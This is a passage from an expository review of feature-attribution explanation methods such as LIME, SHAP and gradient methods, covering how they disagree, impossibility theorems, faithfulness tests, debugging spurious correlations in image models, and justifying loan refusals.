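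Almost all of them (24) thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME reports the weights of a fitted model and SHAP reports shares of a prediction. They looked for conflicts in the ranking instead. Most counted it as disagreement if two explanations had different top features (21), gave them opposite signs (19) or put them in a different order (18). Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into scores. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ most important features in two explanations, then

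$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Signed-rank agreement requires both. All of them range from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean more disagreement.

Say that two methods explain the same loan refusal and each reports its top three features, with a plus for those that raised the risk:

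| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (+) | Debt (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Age (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | History (+) |

Debt and age are in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only age has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 1/3. No feature has both the same position and the same sign, so signed-rank agreement is 0. Someone who saw only the feature agreement score would think the explanations were fairly close, although they disagree on whether debt helped or hurt the applicant.

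Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Besides LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses a LIME-style regression), they tested four gradient methods. The simplest computes the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. Gradient × Input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, SmoothGrad averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

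The methods disagreed more about text than about tables of data. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the 11 most important words in a news article. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs produced rankings that were negatively correlated for some defendants. The results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

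Some of the higher scores show less agreement than they seem to. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven features in the defendants' data. Any two sets of five from those seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not have been lower than 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71.

Careful comparison also takes a lot of computing. For the defendants, exact Shapley values require only 128 combinations of features, but the loan data has 20 features and therefore over a million combinations, so Krishna and colleagues sampled 3,000 of them. At that rate, a company explaining 10,000 decisions would have to query its model 30 million times a day. *Green LIME* likewise notes that LIME users can always reduce random variation by making more altered copies, but that the extra running time and energy add up when so many people use the tool.

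### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. The participants thought 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third were intuitions about the right answer, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

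The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. Only the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their daily work answered this question. Seven had a personal rule, five had no method, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The 86% is therefore 12 answers out of 14, with a 95% interval from 60% to 96%, and the sample included academics. "Arbitrary" is also a little harsh, because the personal rules included preferring methods with a sound theory as well as methods that were easy to install. Still, none of these rules involves checking the explanation against the model.

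Choosing a method by intuition is particularly risky for anyone looking for faults in a model. One interviewee described a loan denial for which one method scored bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another scored it as a reason to lend. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. The first makes the model look more sensible, but if the model had learned to treat bankruptcy as a good sign, the second would be faithful, and a developer who rejected it would discard evidence of a serious fault.

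### Whether disagreement is a sign of error

Two explanations can conflict without either being wrong, because different methods often measure different things. Krishna and colleagues lean towards the view that at least one must be wrong when they suggest that complex models may lead different methods to "differently false explanations".

Suppose a lender's model computes a score by adding 0.02 for each missed payment and 0.001 for each year of age. For a 40-year-old with one missed payment, a gradient method reports the slopes, 0.02 and 0.001, and ranks missed payments first. SHAP with a baseline of zero reports each feature's contribution to the score, 0.02 and 0.04, and ranks age first. Both methods are correct, even though their rank agreement is zero. The borrower can use the slopes to see how another missed payment would change the score, and the contributions to see what makes up the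 current score.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned this observation into a theory. (Han and Lakkaraju also worked on the disagreement study.) They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and the four gradient methods, all fit a simple model to the complex one around a given input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit it and in how they measure the error. Han and colleagues then proved that no explanation can be good in every neighbourhood. Let $f$ be the complex model, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of simple models allowed as explanations, and $\ell$ the measure of error. The distance between them is the worst error that even the best simple model makes:

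$$d(f,\mathcal{G})=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. In the age model, for example, the rising line is accurate between 35 and 55 but badly wrong at 25, and any line that did better at 25 would do worse elsewhere.

Han and colleagues also offer a test for choosing a method. If the complex model is a weighted sum, the explanation should recover its weights. For continuous features, such as income, the simple gradient method and SmoothGrad pass, while the standard forms of LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients return the weights multiplied by the inputs. For features that are either present or absent, Han and colleagues recommend LIME or KernelSHAP. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for other discrete features, such as counts. This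 advice conflicts with the habit of using LIME and SHAP for any data in a table, but it assumes that the user wants weights rather than contributions.

The theory helps users who know which changes to the input they care about. For example, a 45-year-old borrower who wants to know how their risk will change over the next ten years should use the narrow neighbourhood. The theory helps much less when a manager asks why the model refused someone, because the manager has not specified a neighbourhood. Both explanations are correct, but the refusal letter still has to give a main reason. To choose it, someone has to decide what the letter is for, and they cannot work that out from the properties of the two methods.

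Some disagreements do indicate a problem. Han and colleagues note that, as far as they know, LIME software does not set aside altered copies to check its fitted model, so the model may fit the quirks of a small sample. A simple check is to run the same method twice with the same settings. If the results conflict, the cause is random noise, not a difference in the question. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because methods with the same assumptions will miss the same things. LIME with equal weights and SHAP gave the loan applicant exactly the same scores, and those scores were misleading.

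Some researchers therefore use disagreement between explanations to learn about the model. *XALIGN* (2026) proposes visual tools for investigating it. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to how methods fill in absent features and handle interactions, and looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. In the first loan model, it would make sense to separate applicants by credit history. High debt adds 0.10 to the risk of everyone with a long history and 0.50 to the risk of everyone with a short one. Within each group there is no interaction to divide between features, and the lender learns more from these two figures than from a single averaged score.

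### What the impossibility theorems prove

If users have to state their question precisely anyway, they may not need an attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered using an attribution to work out how a model would respond if one feature changed. Their main theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if each feature gets the score it would have by itself when features do not interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

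The age model illustrates the problem. It has a single feature, so completeness requires that feature's score to equal the prediction minus the baseline. Compared with a borrower of 25, a borrower of 45 gets 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35. This borrower's risk rises to 0.20 at 55, although the negative score could easily be read as meaning that risk falls with age. If we change the model so that the risk at 55 is 0.05, the score is still −0.35, because neither the prediction nor the baseline has changed. The score therefore doesn't show whether the borrower's risk is about to rise or fall.

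Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can be done in general. For any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both, because it can bend further away to make the sums come out right. A user who relies on the score to tell two kinds of behaviour apart therefore faces this limit:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. The two add up to 1 for someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin.

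The theorem assumes that the feature takes more than a few values, that some of the baseline data lie outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model belongs to a sufficiently flexible class, as neural networks generally do. It doesn't apply to weighted sums, which aren't flexible enough. Its sensitivity and specificity are worst-case values, the lowest over all the models in the class, so SHAP may still work well on many of the models that people actually build.

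Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets. They then used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and two gradient methods could outperform them on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. They also cite a published study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is not valid in general.

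Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To learn how it responds to a borrower's age, a user can change the age, run the model again and compare the outputs. This works well for a precise question about one or two features. It is less practical when the user does not know which of several hundred features to test, and an attribution may still be a reasonable way to decide which to test first.

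Later theorems reach similar limits by other routes:

- *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on extremely simple functions when features are correlated, but that scores for whole groups of features can succeed.
- *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which function the model could be computing. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. It can become informative under further conditions.
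- *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose proof a computer has checked, shows that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

The last result matters to anyone who retrains a model regularly. If income and spending carry nearly the same information, one version of the model may rely on income and the next, equally accurate, on spending. A complete ranking of the features must then either change between versions or be wrong about one of them. An incomplete ranking avoids this problem by leaving the two features tied.

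### Testing the explanation itself

Users can at least rule out some bad methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for methods that highlight the pixels behind an image model's output. The first test replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers and explains the same image again. If the highlighting hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the model learned and is no use for debugging. The second test trains a model on randomly shuffled labels and compares its highlighting with that of the properly trained model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharp, attractive pictures, among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found insensitive to the model and its data.

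Even these simple tests are open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the first test depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this. A method can also pass the first test while producing meaningless pictures. One that simply scrambled the model's parameters into a picture would pass easily, since different parameters would give a different picture.

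Faithfulness metrics score each explanation, mostly by removing or keeping certain features and measuring how the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the features an explanation picked out are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only those features are kept, so lower is better. The two metrics can favour different explanations.

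Imagine that the lender's model also considers whether the applicant has a guarantor. An applicant with high debt, a short history and no guarantor has a risk of 0.60. One explanation picks out debt as the most important feature and another picks out history:

| Explanation picks | Risk with only that feature kept | Shortfall | Risk with only that feature removed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
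| History | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Debt scores better on sufficiency and history on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues examine this kind of reversal, in which two accepted measures of faithfulness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and describe it as a practical problem for developers and auditors.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the problem. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines "sufficiency" as the extent to which inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction, so a higher value is better. Someone comparing this score with one from a paper where lower is better could easily mistake the better result for the worse one.

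The same conflicts appear in real data. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when Han and colleagues tested explanations by setting features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the simple gradient method did best when they added random noise to the features instead. Each group scored highest on the test that altered inputs the same way its methods do, so the choice of test largely determined which methods did best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and it advises users to apply several and report where they conflict.

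A metric can also miss a difference that matters. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models of physical systems, compared two baselines. The choice of baseline made no meaningful difference to the faithfulness scores, but on one example it changed the attributions so much that users would have to interpret them differently.

*XAI-Units* uses unit tests to work around the lack of known correct explanations. These are small artificial cases in which the tester knows in advance how the model behaves. They can expose a method that fails on interactions, for example, but a method that passes may still fail on a real model with thousands of interactions that nobody has identified.

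Few users check explanations this thoroughly. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge, 38.2% ran sanity checks of some kind, 35.3% used quantitative metrics and 11.8% ran user studies. The most common check therefore tested plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Conflicting scores or broken software

Before users can worry about whether the scores are right, they have to get the tool to run. Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Insights*, sorted 663 questions about explanation tools from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They then asked 52 users which problem affected their work most:

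| Problem | Share of questions | Named as worst |
|---|---|---|
| Integration with the model | 31.07% | 19.23% |
| Plotting | 30.01% | 5.77% |
| Compatibility | 20.36% | 7.69% |
| Installation | 8.14% | 11.54% |
| Performance and resources | 6.78% | 9.62% |
| Disagreement | 2.11% | 36.54% |
| Data transformation | 1.50% | 5.77% |

In typical questions, one person's version of SHAP did not support a particular combination of models, and another person's chart was entirely grey when it should have been red and blue. Nearly half of the questions about integration problems received no answer, and the median wait for an accepted answer was about 13 hours.

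Disagreement between explanations accounted for only 14 Stack Overflow questions, but more survey respondents named it the worst problem than named any other. Roy and colleagues suggest that users deal with technical obstacles first and notice the inconsistencies once the tool works. That is plausible, but the two sources also attract different complaints. Stack Overflow is a natural place to ask about an error message, which conflicting explanations don't produce. The survey listed disagreement as a possible problem, which respondents may not have thought of otherwise.

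The survey does not settle how serious the problem is. Of the 52 respondents, 19 were academics. Opinion was divided, with 42.31% rating disagreement extremely severe and 15.38% rating it not severe at all. When Roy and colleagues asked respondents for the one thing they would change about the tools, 23.1% wanted easier installation and use and 15.4% wanted help with inconsistent explanations. The category is also loose. The paper's sample question is about why two different models rank the same variables differently, which they may properly do.

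A second study suggests that questions about meaning make up more than 2.11% of the total. *Exploring the black box* (Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) analysed discussions on three related forums, including two devoted to data science and AI. Interpreting features accounted for 20.22% of the questions and visualisation for 14.31%, but troubleshooting was again the largest category, at 38.14%. A good deal of the dissatisfaction with these tools therefore probably comes from ordinary software faults, which better engineering could fix.

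### Different uses need different qualities

Once the software works, the best explanation method depends on what the user needs. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 members of the public with investment experience to rate 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5. Participants rated each quality separately for uses such as auditing a model, making a decision with its help and finding out what it can do.

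Faithfulness had the highest average, at 4.31. It scored 4.66 for auditing, clearly ahead of everything else, but 4.10 for a first look at a system's abilities, slightly behind ease of understanding at 4.24. Completeness varied more, from 4.28 for auditing to 3.34 for decision support. One expert explained that someone deciding a single case needs to know how certain the prediction is, not how the whole system works. So an auditor would have good reason to reject a short list of top features that a doctor or loan officer might find adequate.

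These are a small sample's opinions about imagined situations, and people do not always act on such opinions. Consistency with what the user already knows came tenth of the 12 qualities, with an average of 3.46. Yet a match with intuition accounted for a third of the reasons Krishna and colleagues' participants gave for preferring an explanation, and comparison with expert knowledge was the most common check in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey.

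Translucence had the second-highest average, 4.27. Liao and colleagues use the term to mean openness about an explanation's limits, such as the conditions under which it holds. They found that existing methods offered little of it. A lender could provide some with almost no effort by stating next to the scores which borrowers it compared the applicant with.

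## Debugging: from a highlighted feature to a repaired model

Someone who has picked a method and checked its scores still has most of the debugging to do. The work has four steps:

1. Notice that the model has a fault.
2. Locate the fault, which means working out which inputs or features it involves.
3. Find the cause, which is often something in the training data.
4. Repair the model and confirm that the repair worked.

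Hospital X-rays are a good example because they often carry printed markers, such as a letter for the patient's left or right side. Suppose a model has learned to diagnose pneumonia purely from a marker that one ward uses, and the hospital tests it on 1,000 X-rays:

| | With the marker | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 450, all correct | 50, all wrong |
| Healthy patients | 50, all wrong | 450, all correct |

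The model gets 900 of the 1,000 right, so the hospital may well be satisfied. At another hospital that doesn't use the marker, the same model would classify every patient as healthy. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations are most needed for faults like this, where a model is right for the wrong reasons, because ordinary performance figures don't reveal them.

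Some early models for detecting COVID-19 had much the same fault. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined them with heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution score. The heatmaps highlighted the side markers and the shoulder region as well as the lungs. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between images of an infected and an uninfected patient. Inserting a marker that was more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

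Attribution handled the second step here by showing the researchers where to look. The swap then showed that the markers affected the output. The cause was that markers differed consistently between source datasets, which a heatmap of a single image could not show. Engineers interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) had all used explanations to spot a model attending to the wrong thing, and one described going back to the data afterwards to find out why.

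Removing a highlighted feature from the data may not repair the model. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports cropping each X-ray to the lungs, to exclude markers, and removing large age differences between the groups of patients. The models could still tell the data sources apart. The paper suggests that they may have used whether patients were standing or lying down, or the signature of a machine that one COVID-19 ward always used.

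Attribution can also help repair the model. A developer can mark the region that the model should ignore, then retrain the model with a penalty for high attribution scores there. But a better heatmap afterwards doesn't prove that the repair worked, because *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found that an explanation's plausibility and its fidelity to the model can change separately.

### Which faults appear in the scores

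Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four faults in image classifiers and tested whether attributions revealed them. They sorted the faults by whether the problem was in the training data, the model or the input:

| Source of fault | What the researchers did | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Data: spurious correlation | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
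| Data: wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Heatmaps looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Model: lost training | Reset layers of a trained network to random values | Guided backpropagation and related methods missed changes to the higher layers |
| Input: unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other things | Heatmaps often looked normal, though most methods ranked the pixels very differently |

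So a developer who looks for mislabelled examples with heatmaps will probably not find them, however carefully they read the maps.

The methods succeeded with backgrounds, but less uniformly than the paper's main figures suggest. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that put all the weight on the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal, but the researchers had weighted that one by each method's own output for the bare background, so the comparison partly measures each method's consistency with itself.

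The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, reset layers or unfamiliar inputs, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and seldom used the heatmaps.

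That was a sensible way to judge those models. As Idahl and colleagues point out, a fault that makes predictions wrong shows up in ordinary performance measures, so nobody needs an explanation to find it. The model that relied on backgrounds is the better test. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a sound model. With Integrated Gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Most people said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. People did not convincingly reject this model, as Adebayo and colleagues stress, but two of the three methods did make them warier of it.

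### Faults that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who receives a model that diagnoses knee arthritis from a hospital tag on the X-ray, and who does not know that the tag matters. This is harder than checking a dog classifier, where people already know that the model should rely on the dog.

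They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the added signal, they used this score:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an image without the signal, $s$ is the signal, and $j$ is the class the signal accompanied in training. The score is the share of images from outside class $j$ that the model reclassifies as $j$ when the signal is added. The researchers counted a model as defective if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1.

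The four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag fairly well in images that contained it. On hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to an ideal map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The methods also raised false alarms, because they tended to highlight the tag even for normal models that ignored it. A highlighted tag therefore justifies testing the model but doesn't show that it is faulty.

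An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from defective and normal models on such X-rays and concluded that the methods would not alert the engineer. Their results are more ambiguous. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the defective and normal models' heatmaps was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four methods, which the researchers class as weak. The heatmaps did differ, but an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

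Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether such differences carry usable information. For each planted signal, they trained 100 defective models and 100 sound ones on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to judge from a heatmap alone whether the model behind it was defective. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On images that belonged to the affected class but did not contain the signal, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

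So heatmaps can contain evidence of a fault even when people can't see it. But the classifier had learned from 70 defective models and 70 sound ones, all with the same planted signal. Developers looking for an unknown fault don't have such a collection, so the result doesn't yet give them a practical method.

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Some had a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. Besides heatmaps, the researchers tried two other types of explanation. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea that the user names, such as stripes. Influence rankings list the training examples that affected a prediction most. The median ratings were:

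| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw only predictions rated the defective model as highly as the normal one, while those with heatmaps or concept scores rated it a point lower. The paper marks these results as statistically significant. The paper concludes that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because people did not reject the defective model. That is a little too strong, since the explanations did make people hesitate, although this might not have stopped the model from going into use.

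### Whether a heatmap can raise a suspicion

These results suggest an argument about what attribution can do:

1. A heatmap reveals a fault only to someone who knows what the heatmap of a sound model should look like.
2. Nobody has that knowledge when the fault is one that nobody suspects.
3. Attribution is therefore better at confirming suspicions than at raising them.

The first premise is well supported. The data scientist who accepted the peak at age 38 in Kaur and colleagues' exercise had no firm idea of how the curve should look. Software can partly make up for this by picking out unusual explanations. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped the explanations for many images by similarity, so that a person could review the model's main strategies instead of one image after another. They found that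 a classifier recognised horses partly by a watermark on the photographs. (Hans was a horse that seemed to understand language but, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), was reading his questioners' faces.) A person still had to recognise that the watermark was irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a horse.

The horse case also shows that the second premise is too strong. Anyone who knows what a horse looks like can see that something is wrong, so the researchers didn't need to suspect watermarks beforehand. The same is true of the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". General knowledge of the subject is often enough if the wrong feature is visible and obviously irrelevant.

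A heatmap is less useful when nobody can say what the model should use. One experienced practitioner in Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues' *Faulty or Ready?* (2023) gave the example of classifying rooms. A dining room should have a table, but a kitchen can have one too, so a highlighted table could be a good sign or a bad one. A blurred background is even harder to interpret, because a heatmap can show that the model uses the background without showing that the blur is the reason.

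The best-known discovery of an unsuspected fault came from a model that people could read directly. In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network and a rule-based system on the records of pneumonia patients. One of the rules predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains that doctors knew asthmatics with pneumonia were at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have harmed asthmatic patients. The network had probably learned the same pattern, but the researchers discovered it because they could read the rule.

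In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, the same type of inherently interpretable model that Kaur and colleagues tested. In this model, chest pain and a history of heart disease also seemed to lower the risk. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nobody had known about these errors because the old system had no rules about those conditions.

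An additive model also makes this kind of fault easier to repair, because a developer can edit the curve for asthma. Caruana notes that collecting better data instead would be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold the extra treatment from asthmatics to see how many died.

This case is therefore good evidence for readable models but weak evidence for post-hoc explanation. The additive model shows what it has learned about every feature for all patients at once. SHAP explains one patient's prediction at a time, so users learn little about asthma unless they pick a patient who has it.

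The argument thus leaves out a further condition, which is that someone has to look at a case that shows the fault. Idahl and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting every negative film review that contained the word "movie" from a training set. A model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as praise, and on test reviews containing the word its accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than chance. Heatmaps of those reviews made the fault easy to notice, but they accounted for less than 3.3% of the data. If a developer examines $n$ random explanations and a share $p$ of them shows the fault, the chance of seeing it at least once is

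$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in a proportion $p=0.033$ of examples, someone who reads explanations for twenty random examples has a 49% chance of seeing at least one that contains the fault. Reaching a 90% chance takes 69 explanations. Most experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose examples that contain the fault.

A fault may also be invisible in any single explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used a trained algorithm in place of a person to look for the corrupted ages from Kaur and colleagues' exercise. SHAP's scores contained enough information to identify the problem, but scores for only a handful of data points did not.

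Tools can speed up the search. *Shared Interest* (2022) ranks images by how well the model's heatmap matches the area people consider relevant, so an analyst can start with the worst matches. But people first have to decide which area is relevant, and for that they again need to know what a sound model would use.

Weber suspects that experienced developers mainly use LIME and SHAP to confirm what they already believe. The 2025 experiment gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. Few participants found a fault, although spotting the mislabelled longitude took no special expertise. Most apparently didn't think to apply what they knew.

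### How practitioners look for bugs

Practitioners do better when they have more than heatmaps. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) held one-hour sessions in which they asked 18 people with machine-learning experience to take over a bird classifier from a fictional intern and decide whether it was ready for use.

Some of the planted faults caused visible errors. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, so the model failed on woodpeckers without one. Other faults were hidden. The model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, but it still got the right answers because the test photographs had water too.

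Participants could look at heatmaps, a table of the species the model confused, and an expert's notes on how to recognise each bird. They could also see lists of the features the model used, described in words such as "cactus" that crowd workers had used to label the heatmaps. Two-thirds of participants identified bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs with a suitable correction, and some experienced participants found seven.

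The explanations helped people think of causes and remedies. Several participants realised that male pine grosbeaks are red and females yellow, and suggested splitting the species into two classes. Five participants used the lists of features for the whole dataset to get a quick overview, and soon noticed that cactus and water were strange things for a bird classifier to use.

The average probably overstates what participants would have found alone, because the researchers later discussed four failures with each of them. The study also had no comparison group without explanations. Nobody retrained the model, so the study shows that participants could propose sensible repairs but not that the repairs would have worked.

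Participants generally missed the hidden faults unless the researchers nudged them or they came across one while investigating something else. They started from the model's mistakes and often forgot that a class with high accuracy could depend on a bad feature. Some also assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified photograph must be a relevant feature, which was wrong for the mergansers. One participant decided after a few images that the model was biased towards colour in general, found more images that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for anything else.

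The interviews in *Faulty or Ready?* suggest that debugging at work is less thorough. All 18 interviewees worked in companies or public organisations and had at least three years' experience. They usually began with the table of confused classes, and heatmaps were almost the only explanations they used. Only three tested their ideas about the cause before acting on them, for instance by covering part of an image and running the model again. The others usually changed the data or the model and checked whether the results improved. That can fix a problem, but a developer who changes several things at once may never learn which change helped.

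### Finding faults without attribution

Error analysis by subgroup is the simplest alternative. The developer divides the test data into groups and calculates the accuracy for each, as in the table of X-rays with and without the marker. This shows how serious a fault is, which a heatmap does not. Someone has to choose the groups, and few hospitals record which X-rays carry which marker. But hospitals do record where each X-ray came from, so a developer can compare accuracy between hospitals without first suspecting a particular fault. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. A developer who saw accuracy drop at one hospital would know that there was a fault, but not whether the cause was a marker, a machine or the patients.

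Behavioural tests change the input and observe what the model does. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes tests that replace the background of an image, delete the main object, or combine an object from one class with the background of another. If the model's answer follows the background, the model relies on the background. These tests give stronger evidence than a heatmap, and researchers who study heatmaps also depend on them. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score is a behavioural test, as is the exchange of markers in the COVID-19 study.

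The drawback is that the developer has to think of the right change. Wiles and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models Using Off-the-Shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, showed that this can be partly automated. They used one AI model to generate test images and another to describe them, and found specific failures and spurious correlations in existing classifiers. Because the search is open-ended, it can find problems that nobody had in mind.

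Tracing a prediction to the training data addresses the third step, finding the cause. Idahl and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and used influence rankings to help find the wrong ones. Heatmaps missed this kind of fault in the 2020 tests. Influence rankings also carried the most information about planted signals in Cardozo and colleagues' tests, where the classifier that used them was right 80% to 89% of the time.

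People found influence rankings harder to use. In the experiment with 200 participants, those who saw the rankings gave the defective model and the normal one the same median rating. The developer also has to start from the right image. Tracing the diagnosis of a tagged X-ray brings up more tagged X-rays from the training set, which could reveal the cause quickly, but a developer who has never noticed the tag has no reason to choose that X-ray.

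## Justification: giving reasons that can be contested

Developers usually explain a model to repair it, but a lender that rejects an applicant has to explain the decision to someone who may think it is wrong and want it reversed. This kind of justification was the most common goal among the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, and it requires more than an accurate account of the model.

### What caused a refusal and whether it was acceptable

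A causal explanation identifies what produced an output, while a justification shows that the decision was acceptable. Suppose a lender's model raises the estimated risk for everyone in one postcode, and a faithful attribution gives postcode the highest score. The applicant knows the cause of the refusal but has no justification for it. Since a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin, the explanation may even be evidence that the refusal was unfair. If the lender instead blamed a low income, which hardly affected the output, many people would find that persuasive, but it would hide the real reason.

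To justify refusing the applicant with high debt and a short history, the lender would have to show that:

1. the applicant really has high debt and a short history;
2. the model used those facts in the way the lender describes;
3. about 60% of such borrowers really do default;
4. it is lawful and fair to hold those facts against someone;
5. the limit above which the lender refuses people is reasonable.

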